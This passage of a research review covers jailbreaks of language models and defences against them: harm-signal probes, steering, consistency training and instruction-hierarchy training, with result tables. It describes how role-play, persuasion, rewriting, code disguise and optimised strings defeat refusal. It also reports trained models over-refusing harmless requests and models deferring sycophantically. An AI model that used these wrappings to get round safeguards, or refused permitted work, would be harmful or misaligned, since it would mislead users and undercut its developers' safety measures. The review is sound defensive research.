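With Qwen2, a detector built from the signal identified 75 percent of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8 percent for the guard model Llama Guard 3. Qwen2 complied with these requests even though it contained information that identified them as harmful.

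Chua and colleagues found that rewriting a request or disguising it as code suppressed the signal. The model may really have failed to notice the harm in the rewritten requests, but this technique changes the wording of the request itself, so there need not be any irrelevant text for the model to ignore. Oddly, the rewritten requests still activated the refusal direction even though the model complied, so activating that direction evidently does not guarantee a refusal.

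These tests of the harm signal covered role-play, persuasion, rewriting, disguised code and added suffixes, but not padding. Measuring the harm signal as padding grows would show whether a chat model gradually stops detecting the harm, as guard models seem to.

### Putting the signal back

If a jailbreak works because the harm signal doesn't reach the start of the answer, restoring the signal there should restore refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues added back the part of the signal that role-play had removed, and in some settings the model then refused every request. But they computed and tested this correction on the same requests, so the refusal rate would probably be lower on new ones.

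Another correction, tested on new requests, steered the model towards its average state when the fictional scenario is absent. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Harmful help | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +59.2 | +33.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +74.6 | +87.4 |

In Gemma, the edit increased refusal of harmless requests even more than refusal of harmful ones, so it did not help the model tell the two apart. This over-refusal is a much worse side effect than Chen and colleagues saw when they amplified attention to harmful text in guard models, though a guard model only has to judge whether text is harmful.

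Chua and colleagues instead trained models to connect the two signals. For harmful prompts, their method penalises the model unless both the harm signal and the refusal signal exceed a margin *m*:

penalty = max(0, *m* − harm) + max(0, *m* − refusal).

For harmless prompts, it penalises either signal for being positive. The method applies the same rule while the model writes its answer, to catch requests whose harm becomes apparent only then. (Irpan and colleagues' activation consistency training also changes internal states, but by making those for a wrapped prompt resemble those for the plain one.)

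The training cut average attack success to less than a quarter of its original level in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and slightly reduced over-refusal. This suggests that a weak link between recognising harm and refusing is part of the problem. But the training also included ordinary examples of refusal, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new penalty alone.

### Separating the goal from the framing

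Researchers can also look for a prompt's framing in a model's internal states. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, built a set of 6,269 prompts, many of which share either a goal or a framing, but not both. They left the language model unchanged and used pairs of these prompts to train a small network that splits the model's internal state into a goal part and a framing part.

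The split separated goal from framing only partly. In Llama-3-8B, the goal explained 37 percent of the variation in the goal part, and the framing explained 18 percent. In the framing part, the framing explained 22 percent and the goal explained 18 percent. Goal and framing information were also strongest at different layers, which Farzam and colleagues take as a sign that models process them along different pathways. A model has to represent a wrapped prompt's goal to carry it out, so it is not surprising that the goal remains readable.

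They then built a jailbreak detector that uses only the framing part. It learns what framings look like in about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags any prompt whose framing differs too much from those. On their own test set, the better version of the detector was right 74 to 94 percent of the time across eight models, compared with 59 to 75 percent for JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses internal states. On an existing set of jailbreaks, a simpler version had higher accuracy than JBShield in three of four models, but its F1 score was no higher in any of them.

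Because the detector doesn't use the goal, it should also work on kinds of harm that were not in its training data. For the same reason, it might flag a harmless request in an unusual fictional setting. To avoid that, a detector would have to check for harm as well as framing, for example by using the separate harm signal that persists at the request in many role-play jailbreaks.

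## Training models to answer as if the wrapping were absent

Researchers have to repeat an edit to a model's activations on every prompt, whereas training changes the model permanently. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a wrapped prompt as it does to the plain one. Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it against jailbreaks and sycophancy, both of which they attribute to irrelevant cues. They tried training models to give the same answers with and without the cues, and separately to have the same internal states. Training on internal states worked much less well against jailbreaks than training on answers, although it should be a good defence if jailbreaks work by distracting the model.

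### Matching answers and matching internal states

Output consistency training, which other researchers had devised to reduce sycophancy, needs no example answers written by people. The researchers give the model the plain request and record its answer, *y*. They then train the model to give the same answer to the wrapped request by minimising

loss = −log P(*y* | wrapped prompt).

The model itself generates the recorded answer just before training, so the answer reflects the model's current abilities and the developer's current refusal policy.

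Activation consistency training doesn't use answers at all. The original model reads the plain prompt, and the researchers record its internal state at each token and layer. They then train the model to reproduce those states when it reads the wrapped prompt:

loss = average over *t* and *l* of ‖*h*(*t*, *l*) − *h*₀(*t*, *l*)‖².

Here *h*(*t*, *l*) is the state of the model being trained at token *t* and layer *l* of the wrapped prompt, and *h*₀(*t*, *l*) is the original model's state at the matching token of the plain prompt. The loss is zero if the wrapping has no effect on the states being compared.

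Only tokens that appear in both prompts can match. When Irpan and colleagues trained on every position, the models behaved erratically, so they used only the text that both prompts share at the end. This text includes the request if all of the wrapping comes before it, but if some of the wrapping comes after, the shared text may contain little more than the markers between the user's text and the answer.

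### Results on jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues took the training requests from a public set of harmful requests and wrapped them in several ways, including role-play, added strings and long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 pairs per model.

They then tested the models on other harmful requests, using some wrappings that were in the training and some that were not. The table shows, in percentages, how often attacks succeeded on one test set, ClearHarm, and how often each model answered harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

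| Model | Attack success, untrained | Activation | Output | Harmless answered, untrained | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 | 98.1 | 95.2 | 73.1 |

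Output consistency lowered attack success more than activation consistency did in every model. Averaged over two jailbreak test sets, the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 57.5 percent before training, 38.1 percent with activation consistency and 5.7 percent with output consistency. On two sets of harmless requests that look harmful, the model answered 93.8 percent before training, 88.3 percent with activation consistency and 75.5 percent with output consistency. Using both methods together gave nearly the same results as output consistency alone.

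The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. Before training, Gemma 3 27B resisted a user's wrong suggestion on 67.8 percent of questions. Activation consistency raised this to 80.1 percent and output consistency to 79.5 percent. If jailbreaks and sycophancy both came from irrelevant text disturbing the model's internal states, restoring those states should help with both about equally.

Output consistency doesn't seem to work by restoring the states either. Irpan and colleagues tracked the states while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy and found that output training moved those for wrapped and plain prompts further apart, even as the answers became more alike. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) replicated this comparison. A model can therefore learn to resist an irrelevant cue without processing the prompt as if the cue were absent.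 It might instead learn to detect the cue and override it.

### Limits of the activation results

The weaker results for activation consistency on jailbreaks may be partly due to the position of the wrapping. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) notes that the matching stretch is, in practice, the end of the chat template, just before the answer. Training there does not stop the model from processing the request itself quite differently when it is wrapped. Still, these template markers are a sensible place to intervene, because optimised suffixes have their main effect there and the harm signal fades there in role-play jailbreaks.

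The training also removed only part of the wrapping's effect. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, Irpan and colleagues copied the states from the plain prompt into the run on the wrapped prompt, at every layer and token. The model then resisted wrong suggestions 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent. Training the model to produce such states on its own raised the figure only to 64 percent. A method that matched the states better might also do better on jailbreaks, but Irpan and colleagues did not try copying states on jailbreak prompts.

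The growing distance between states is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from sycophancy training on one small model, not from jailbreak training. If the researchers measured distance from the original model's states, as the loss does, it could grow simply because training shifted the model's states on all prompts, wrapped or not.

### Ignoring the wrapping or refusing because of it

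After output consistency training, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 27 percent of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, up from 2 percent. A model that had learned to ignore jailbreak wrappings would have answered these requests, so Gemini had apparently learned, at least in part, to treat the style as a reason to refuse.

This is unsurprising, because the recorded answer in every training pair was a refusal. Nothing in the training discouraged the model from refusing everything that resembled a jailbreak. The model also refused more requests that only sound dangerous and have no wrapping. The share it answered fell from 89.5 to 77.9 percent.

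The over-refusal figures are rough because they come from only 105 and 86 requests, and the automated judge agreed with the researchers on only 79 percent of a deliberately difficult sample. Irpan and colleagues also found that other training settings caused milder over-refusal but reduced jailbreaks less. They expect that adding harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data would solve the over-refusal. These examples would also make the method a better test of the distraction explanation, because the model could no longer do well by refusing whenever a request is wrapped.

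Another of their comparisons suggests that matching the model's own answers isn't essential. They trained the Gemma 3 models on refusals written by the older Gemma 2 models. Attack success on ClearHarm fell to 3.9 percent in the 4B model and 6.1 percent in the 27B model, lower than with output consistency, but the models also refused more harmless requests. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, older refusals worked less well than its own. The successful methods all give the model practice in refusing wrapped requests, which fits mismatched generalisation at least as well as distraction.

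### Training attention to stay on the request

Gautam and colleagues tried training other parts of the model to be consistent. In attention consistency training, each head learns to distribute its attention at the tokens shared by the wrapped and plain prompts as it did on the plain prompt. This tests fairly directly whether jailbreaks depend on a shift of attention. They also trained the feed-forward modules' activity on the wrapped prompt to match their activity on the plain one. The table shows the percentage of ClearHarm attacks that succeeded after each kind of training.

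| Model | Untrained | Output | Feed-forward | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51 | 61 | 52 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49 | 51 | 50 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 27 | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6 | 8 | 11 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 34 | 36 | 30 |

Attention consistency halved attack success in the two Gemma models but helped little in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In Qwen3 4B, which had refused nearly everything, attack success rose from 6 to 27 percent. On held-out requests from the same collection as the training data, average attack success across the five models was 23 percent before training and 25 percent after. Keeping attention on the request may therefore help some models, but not all.

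Output consistency achieved almost nothing here, although it had worked well on the same two Gemma 3 models for Irpan and colleagues. A shortage of data may be the reason. After filtering, Gautam and colleagues had 65 to 175 harmful requests per model, and they trained only small add-on modules.

They also measured attention in three chat models under several jailbreak wrappings. As in the suffix attacks described earlier, the wrappings drew attention away from the request, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. This loss of attention may still contribute to the jailbreaks, but it doesn't determine whether they succeed.

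### Correcting the model's own answers

Output consistency shows the model finished refusals and never the mistakes it makes itself. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model write its own answer to the wrapped prompt at each step of training. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the plain prompt and computes how probable it finds each token of that answer. For token *yₜ*, the training signal is

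δₜ = log P(*yₜ* | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) − log P₀(*yₜ* | plain prompt, earlier tokens),

where P₀ is the probability from the frozen copy. Training makes tokens with a high δ less probable.

Suppose the model opens its answer with "Sure", and that it gave this opening a probability of 0.6 while the frozen copy gives it 0.001 (the numbers are invented). Then δ is log(0.6 / 0.001), or about 6.4, and training strongly lowers the probability of that opening. If the model opens with "Sorry" at a probability of 0.3 and the frozen copy gives it 0.95, δ is about −1.2, and training raises the probability of that opening. Later words probably matter less, because once a harmful answer has begun, even the frozen copy will often give the rest of it a fairly high probability.

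Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests placed in role-play and similar scenarios. After training with either this method or output consistency, almost no jailbreaks from a fixed set succeeded. The researchers then trained a separate model to write new jailbreaks against each defended model, with up to 40 attempts per request. The table shows the attacking model's success rate and the models' scores on a test of following exact instructions, both in percent.

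| Model | Attack success, untrained | Output | On-policy | Instructions followed, untrained | Output | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 | 84.3 | 45.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 | 84.1 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 10.2 | 62.1 |

On-policy training made the two Qwen models more resistant to the new jailbreaks than output consistency did. In gpt-oss-20b, both methods reduced the jailbreak success rate to zero, but output consistency also cut the model's score on a mathematics test from 90.6 to 6.8 percent. A model that damaged might have trouble giving competent harmful help even when it doesn't refuse, so its zero success rate is weak evidence of how well it learned to refuse.

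On-policy training also made all three models worse at following instructions, and Qwen3-8B's mathematics score fell from 80.8 to 59.2 percent. The title's "minimal capability degradation" therefore understates the losses in the jailbreak experiments, although on-policy training usually did less damage than output consistency. The training and the fixed test both used role-play and scenario wrappings, so the results don't show whether the resistance extends to padding.

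### Sycophancy training and jailbreak resistance

None of the gains in jailbreak resistance described so far are evidence that training against ordinary distraction also helps against jailbreaks, because the training pairs were jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues trained separate models to resist sycophancy and jailbreaks, and they don't report testing the sycophancy-trained models on jailbreaks or the jailbreak-trained models on sycophancy.

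Gautam and colleagues ran such a test on Gemma 3 27B. They trained the model's feed-forward activity to ignore users' wrong suggestions, which cut sycophancy by 96 percent but lowered attack success on ClearHarm only from 49 to 47 percent. A user's mistaken opinion is irrelevant to a factual question, so the model had learned to ignore one kind of irrelevant text almost completely and was still about as easy to jailbreak. This is evidence against the distraction explanation, though it comes from one model and one training method.

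In the other direction, training for output consistency on jailbreak pairs reduced sycophancy by 58 percent. Gautam and colleagues take this as a sign that sycophancy and jailbreaks share some structure. But the same training left attack success at 51 percent, so the reduction can't have come from resistance to jailbreaks. Oddly, training on sycophancy pairs reduced sycophancy by only about a third in this model. The jailbreak pairs may have made the model less willing to go along with users in general.

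After a third version of the model learned to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers, it became 14.4 percentage points more susceptible to misleading arguments in a prompt. Learning to disregard one kind of context evidently doesn't teach a model to disregard irrelevant context in general. Gautam and colleagues also write that this training raised attack success to 87 percent, but an appendix gives 87 percent as the model's refusal rate, which would mean the opposite. The discrepancy has little effect on the sycophancy comparison, since 47 and 49 percent are close whichever rate they describe.

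Sycophancy may involve more than distraction. Han and colleagues describe how Qwen3-8B reasoned about a lung cancer question after the prompt attributed a wrong answer to a leading expert. The untrained model recalled the relevant study and identified the right answer, then chose the wrong one because the expert had endorsed it. This is a single example, but it looks more like deference than losing track of the question. It resembles a role-play jailbreak in which the model detects the harm and complies anyway.

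### When the plain answer is already wrong

Consistency training copies whatever the model does on the plain prompt, good or bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested what happens when that behaviour is bad. They gave open-weight models various faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training.

To make a model sycophantic, they trained it to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems. It then tended to confirm wrong answers as well. Activation consistency raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. Output consistency raised it by an average of 10 points but lowered it in 7 of 20 runs, so its effect is less certain.

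This doesn't contradict the improvements that Irpan and colleagues found, because their models usually answered plain questions well and so had good behaviour to copy. Africa and Mani point out that their own models were already sycophantic, so the answers recorded on plain prompts were often sycophantic too. The other five methods train a model on answers it has generated and, in most cases, selected or revised. In Llama 3.1 models, these methods made the base version much more sycophantic but had almost no net effect on the chat-trained version.

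Consistency training made some faults worse, but both the activation and output versions greatly reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to strengthen habits that stay stable when the prompt changes, such as agreeing with the user, and to weaken erratic ones.

Consistency training can extend refusal to wrapped prompts only if the model already refuses the plain request. Filtering the training pairs, as Irpan and colleagues did, guards against teaching the model to copy its compliance with the plain request. Refusal is also worth checking after consistency training for other purposes. The models that Africa and Mani trained went from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on a test of harmful requests scored from 0 to 1, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

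### The cost of ignoring too much

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the text around a request can also make a model miss information it needs. Han and colleagues measured a drop in instruction-following, which would be expected if models had started to ignore relevant parts of a prompt, but more frequent refusals would also lower the score.

In the clearest example, Gautam and colleagues put biographical facts about a famous person into the prompt, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model often began to answer as that person. With 32 facts, it took on the identity of harmful figures 93 percent of the time and of harmless ones 97 percent of the time. They then used output consistency, with only facts about Hitler, to train the model to answer as if the facts were absent.

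The trained model no longer took on the identity of any of the 44 people tested, including Einstein and Shakespeare. Training on facts about Gandhi instead had the same effect, so the model had learned to ignore biographical context in general. Gautam and colleagues count this as a success because the model's answers to moral questions stayed harmless. But the model would be less useful for safe requests, such as a history lesson from a simulated Einstein.

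Similar training could make a model ignore relevant context, such as a hospital's statement that its users are nurses. To avoid this, developers could include training pairs in which the context should change the answer, alongside pairs in which it shouldn't. But they would then have to decide when context should matter, and much of the appeal of consistency training is that it needs few human judgements about the right answer. Training on an instruction hierarchy addresses part of this problem by teaching the model whose instructions should count.

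## Training on harmless distractions and testing on harmful requests

If jailbreaks work by distracting a model, training it to ignore harmless irrelevant text should make it harder to jailbreak. No published study appears to have tested this directly. In the closest studies, jailbreaks worked less often on models trained with harmless conflicts between instructions. But those models were trained to reject instructions, which is a different skill from ignoring irrelevant text.

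### The ideal test

Researchers would train two copies of a chat model on the same harmless questions, one with the questions alone and the other with irrelevant statements added. Neither copy's training data would include harmful requests, refusals or instructions that the model should disregard. They would then test both copies on the same harmful requests, some plain and some wrapped in padding, nesting or role-play.

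The copy trained without distractors is necessary because further training can weaken refusal whatever it teaches. Africa and Mani, for example, saw compliance with harmful requests rise in nearly all of their training runs. Let *W* be the attack success rate with wrapping and *P* the share of plain harmful requests that a model fulfils. The benefit of distractor training is then

benefit = (*W*₀ − *P*₀) − (*W*₁ − *P*₁),

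where 0 marks the copy trained without distractors and 1 the copy trained with them. Suppose the first copy fulfils 4 percent of plain requests and 40 percent of those in role-play, and the second fulfils 3 and 30 percent (the numbers are invented). The benefit is 36 − 27, or 9 percentage points.

Finding no benefit would count against the distraction explanation only if the training had worked. Researchers would therefore have to show that new kinds of harmless distractor also hurt the second copy less, and they would need to measure over-refusal.

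Gautam and colleagues came close to this design when they trained a model to disregard users' wrong opinions and found it about as easy to jailbreak as before. But an opinion can also sway a model because the model defers to the user, so neutral statements would be a better test of whether it ignores irrelevant context. Irpan and colleagues and Han and colleagues both used harmful requests in their jailbreak training, so their studies don't fit this design.

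Four other studies trained models to disregard material that was mostly harmless. Two concern the instruction hierarchy. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) trained models to follow formatting rules in the system prompt when the user contradicts them. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, did something similar with a wider range of rules. The table ranks the four studies by how close they are to the ideal test, closest first.

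| Study | What the model learns to disregard | Safety examples in the training data | Test on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Conflicting instructions | None | Jailbreaks, with safety rules in the system prompt |
| Guo and colleagues | Conflicting instructions written by an attacking model | No jailbreak tasks, but a few tasks close to safety | Sensitive conversations, with a safety policy in the system prompt |
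| *Lost in the Noise* | Irrelevant documents, chats and misleading text | Yes | None after training |
| *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* | Unrelated tasks with hidden instructions | Apparently none | None |

### Rewarding a model for finding the useful passage

*Lost in the Noise* introduces NoisyInstruct, a training set built from questions and answers, which has the right kind of distractor for this experiment. Some questions come with a distractor, some with a hint that helps but doesn't give away the answer, and some with both. The distractors are of the same three types as in the paper's NoisyBench tests but come from different sources.

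The researchers used this set to train three models in three ways. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce the useful information and the answer. In reinforcement learning, it received an outcome reward for a correct final answer. The third method added a "rationale-aware reward" for copying or paraphrasing the useful information in a marked part of the model's reasoning. The outcome reward alone doesn't distinguish between a model that used the right passage and one that remembered the answer.

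Supervised training lowered the overall score in eight of the nine combinations of model and distractor, which the researchers attribute to the model forgetting earlier skills. The outcome reward raised it in eight, and the two rewards together raised it in all nine. The largest reported gain for Qwen3-4B, from 35.7 to 55.5 with random documents, is an error. The harmonic mean of the eleven published scores is 44.6, so the gain is about 25 percent rather than 55.

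The table below shows the average score on the three alignment sets.

| Model and distractor | Before training | Supervised | Outcome reward | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random documents | 69.8 | 51.5 | 69.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, misleading text | 66.9 | 51.5 | 78.3 | 80.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random documents | 54.7 | 74.7 | 68.5 | 75.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, misleading text | 51.0 | 75.0 | 71.9 | 80.0 |
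| Qwen3-30B, random documents | 68.7 | 59.6 | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, misleading text | 73.9 | 53.6 | 73.6 | 75.7 |

With misleading text and both rewards, Qwen3-4B improved on all three sets, from 72.3 to 86.9, 59.7 to 76.3 and 68.7 to 76.7. Random documents are the closest match to padding, but with those the two Qwen models gained only about 1 point. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained much more, though with random documents supervised training helped it nearly as much.

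None of these sets measures refusal. The comparison of training methods also leaves out scores on prompts without distractors, so part of each gain could come from models getting better at the tests in general.

Even a jailbreak test on these models would not settle the question, because the collection behind NoisyInstruct includes safety examples. The works the researchers cite for these examples include the pruning study by Hasan and colleagues, which wrapped harmful tasks in jailbreak prompts. If the trained models resisted jailbreaks, the safety examples could be the reason. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the models without those examples.

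### Unrelated tasks with hidden instructions

*Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* put an unrelated task, such as a logic puzzle or a competition mathematics problem, into a prompt. The task came with a hidden instruction, for example to choose a particular option in a multiple-choice test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most resistant, and its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 99 percent to between 85 and 90 percent. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 89 percent to less than 1 percent with every type of inserted task.

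Much of what the researchers call distraction looks like the models obeying hidden instructions. In five of the six models, hidden instructions with no task attached lowered accuracy on the general-knowledge test about as much as the tasks did. DeepSeek-R1 again scored below 1 percent. Simple arithmetic could also lower accuracy as much as competition problems, which would be surprising if the models failed because the tasks used up their effort.

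To build a defence, the researchers inserted such tasks into ordinary prompts and collected answers from three other models. They kept about 5,100 good answers for supervised training and 1,500 pairs of better and worse answers, all from mathematics, coding and instruction-following. Training on both raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the general-knowledge test with distractors from 4.5 to 57.8 percent. Its accuracy without distractors fell only slightly, from 84.0 to 82.1 percent, so its distractibility dropped from about 80 points to 24. Nearly all of the gain came from the supervised examples.

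The defence helped less with other models and tests. DeepSeek-Llama-8B gained 9 points on the same test and lost 2 when judging other models' answers. Its reported gain of 39.9 points on instruction-following is a mistake, because the published score of 56.6 is the sum, not the average, of its scores with three distractors (16.5, 18.1 and 22.0). The average is 18.9, so the real gain is about 2 points.

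The researchers did not test whether the trained models refused harmful requests. They released the training data, so others could repeat the training on Qwen3-8B and run a jailbreak test. A fall in attack success would be hard to interpret, though, because the model was trained to reject instructions as well as to ignore irrelevant material. Finding no change would be more informative, because the model would have become far less distractible.

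### Why a conflicting instruction is not irrelevant text

Guo and colleagues define the instruction hierarchy in a way that makes the difference precise. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible answers and *C*ᵢ the set of answers that the instructions at level *i* allow, starting with the system prompt. At each level,

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

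Suppose the system prompt requires answers in JSON, a structured data format. If the user asks for a joke, the model should give a joke in JSON. If the user asks for plain text, no answer satisfies both instructions, so the model should still answer in JSON.

An irrelevant sentence doesn't rule out any answers, so a model could skip it and still answer correctly. But the model has to read the user's instructions and compare them with the system prompt to know which ones to follow.

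The same applies to the instructions in role-play and nesting. A request to answer as a pirate narrows the set of acceptable answers, and if the pirate's captain then makes a harmful request, no answer can satisfy both the request and a safety policy. Training on the hierarchy should therefore help against role-play attacks even if they don't work by distracting the model.

A distracted model can still break the hierarchy if it loses track of an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) used models' written reasoning to separate this failure from two others. In one, the model identifies both instructions but prioritizes the wrong one. In the other, it reaches the right decision but then writes an answer that breaks the rule.

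They placed up to eight harmless exchanges between a system instruction and a user message that contradicted it. When the instruction was a formatting rule, the models generally broke it more often as the number of exchanges grew, and Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B increasingly did so because they had missed the instruction. In a separate test, Gemma was told to answer only in English, but the user asked for French. It followed the rule 61.7 percent of the time with one exchange in between and never with eight. When asked directly, it still detected the conflict almost every time. Harmless padding can therefore make a model stop following a rule even when it is able to recognise the conflict.

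The results were different for safety rules. In these tests, forgetting a safety rule was seldom the reason a model broke it. Gemma followed the rules at every distance. Qwen's failures came mainly from prioritizing the wrong instruction, while in most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures, the model reasoned correctly and then broke the rule. However, these rules concerned secret codes and system access, not dangerous requests, and written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes.

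### From formatting conflicts to jailbreaks

Zheng and colleagues came closest to the ideal test. They started from 7,192 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as highlighting at least eight sections of the answer. In half of the prompts, another model rewrote the user's message to contradict the rule, for instance by asking for no special formatting. They then used reinforcement learning to train models to reason about the two instructions and follow the system prompt. None of the training examples concerned safety.

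For the jailbreak test, the researchers added a system prompt that told the models not to answer questions about dangerous or sensitive issues. The table compares each model before and after training, with this system prompt both times. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Harmless prompts answered, before | Harmless prompts answered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
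| Qwen3-4B | 73.3 | 54.7 | 98.4 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.1 | 41.3 | 99.2 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.6 | 31.8 | 98.4 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 38.2 | 24.0 | 98.8 | 96.4 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 88.1 | 71.1 | 98.4 | 96.0 |

Attack success fell by 14 to 23 points, and the models answered harmless prompts almost as often as before. Training on harmless material can therefore make jailbreaks less effective, although many still worked.

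The researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on the same number of prompts, but without conflicts. Its attack success rate was 58.0 percent. This suggests that ordinary practice in following instructions accounts for about 6 points of the 23-point fall and that adding conflicts accounts for the other 17, as the competing-objectives explanation predicts.

The study has no condition with irrelevant text. Researchers could create one by replacing each contradictory request in the training set with a neutral statement of the same length. If training on that version lowered attack success as much as training on conflicts did, distraction would become a much stronger explanation. If it did no better than training on prompts without conflicts, the skill that transfers would be resolving conflicts.

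It is also unclear whether the training strengthened the refusals that the models had learned from their developers. The researchers report jailbreak results for the trained models only with the safety rules in the system prompt. In the untrained Qwen3-8B, those rules alone, without any advice about conflicts, lowered attack success from 86.7 to 70.5 percent. The training may have made the models better at obeying a written rule without strengthening their own refusals. A jailbreak test of the trained models without the rules would show whether those refusals also improved.

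Reasoning during training affected the balance between safety and usefulness. When Qwen3-8B was trained without writing out its reasoning, its attack success rate fell further, to 27.6 percent, the lowest of the three versions, but it answered only 77.6 percent of harmless prompts.

### OpenAI's training on harmless rules

Guo and colleagues applied the same idea to GPT-5-Mini. Their tasks set simple rules, such as never revealing a PIN or always including a certain word, and a program checks whether the answer complies. During training, an attacking model writes a message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, then tests and revises it. Other tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, so that GPT-5-Mini can't do well by refusing everything.

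The researchers left out jailbreak tasks because a program can't grade them reliably. But some of the tasks they included resemble safety tasks, such as one that forbids personal information and one that apparently checks for sexual content. The model was also trained to resist messages designed to manipulate it, which is closer to jailbreak training than learning to ignore a stray sentence about a neighbour's shampoo.

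With a safety policy in its system prompt, the trained model gave unsafe answers 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.6 percent for the original model. It was safer than the original in every category of harm, whether or not the original had the same policy. The researchers suggest that a harmful request conflicts with the policy, so a model that has learned to settle conflicts will refuse it.

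These figures come from difficult conversations of the kind ChatGPT users have, not from a set of jailbreaks, so the study is a weaker test of transfer than the one by Zheng and colleagues. As in that study, the safety policy contributes to the result, and the researchers give no unsafe-answer rate for the trained model without it. They also report an average safety score of 0.957 for the same training when they compare different mixtures of tasks. An unsafe-answer rate of 0.7 percent would correspond to a safety score of 0.993, so the two results must come from different conditions or scoring.

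That comparison shows how easily a model can learn to refuse too much. Without the harmless requests that look forbidden, the average safety score rose from 0.957 to 0.974, but helpfulness fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

The model's score on another test, which has "distractors" in its name, rose from 0.88 to 0.95. Guo and colleagues list it among tests of conflict between system and user instructions, so the gain is poor evidence that the model became better at ignoring irrelevant text. The score on a companion set of handwritten conflicts also rose by 0.07.

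The model lost little ability in training. Its scores on science and mathematics tests stayed level or rose slightly, while a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The training also protected the model reasonably well against human attackers. Paid testers, who could revise their attacks as often as they liked, got the original model to break the rules in 36.2 percent of tasks and the trained model in 11.7 percent. However, they attacked the same kinds of harmless rules that the model had trained on.

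### Doubts about earlier hierarchy training

OpenAI had already used a form of hierarchy training on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested the model by hiding a second task in the text it was supposed to process. They rated how well it did the hidden task from 0 to 1, and it scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two test sets. On its assigned tasks, with nothing hidden in the text, it had scored 0.71 and 0.73.

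The model therefore did the hidden tasks about as well as it normally did its assigned tasks. A distracted model should do badly at both, so this looks like a failure to decide whose instructions to follow. The result would be weaker evidence about the hierarchy if the assigned task and the text containing the hidden task were both in the user's message, because the hierarchy would then rank them equally.

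Jia and colleagues also retested two methods, StruQ and SecAlign, that train a model to ignore instructions in the text it processes. Earlier evaluations had relied mainly on a single hidden instruction to print a fixed phrase. With more varied tasks, handwritten attacks still mostly failed, scoring 0.03 to 0.14 against versions of Llama-3-8B trained with these methods. Attacks with an automatically optimised string scored 0.80 and 0.88 against StruQ and 0.24 and 0.72 against SecAlign. StruQ training lowered the model's score on ordinary language tasks from 0.65 to 0.54, and SecAlign training lowered it to 0.48.

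These experiments didn't include harmful requests, but they may help show how far any transfer could extend. Both methods trained the model directly to ignore embedded instructions, yet an optimised string could still make it follow them. Similar strings can also jailbreak chat models. Training on harmless distractions might therefore make handwritten jailbreaks less successful but leave a model vulnerable to optimised ones, so the ideal test should report results for the two separately.
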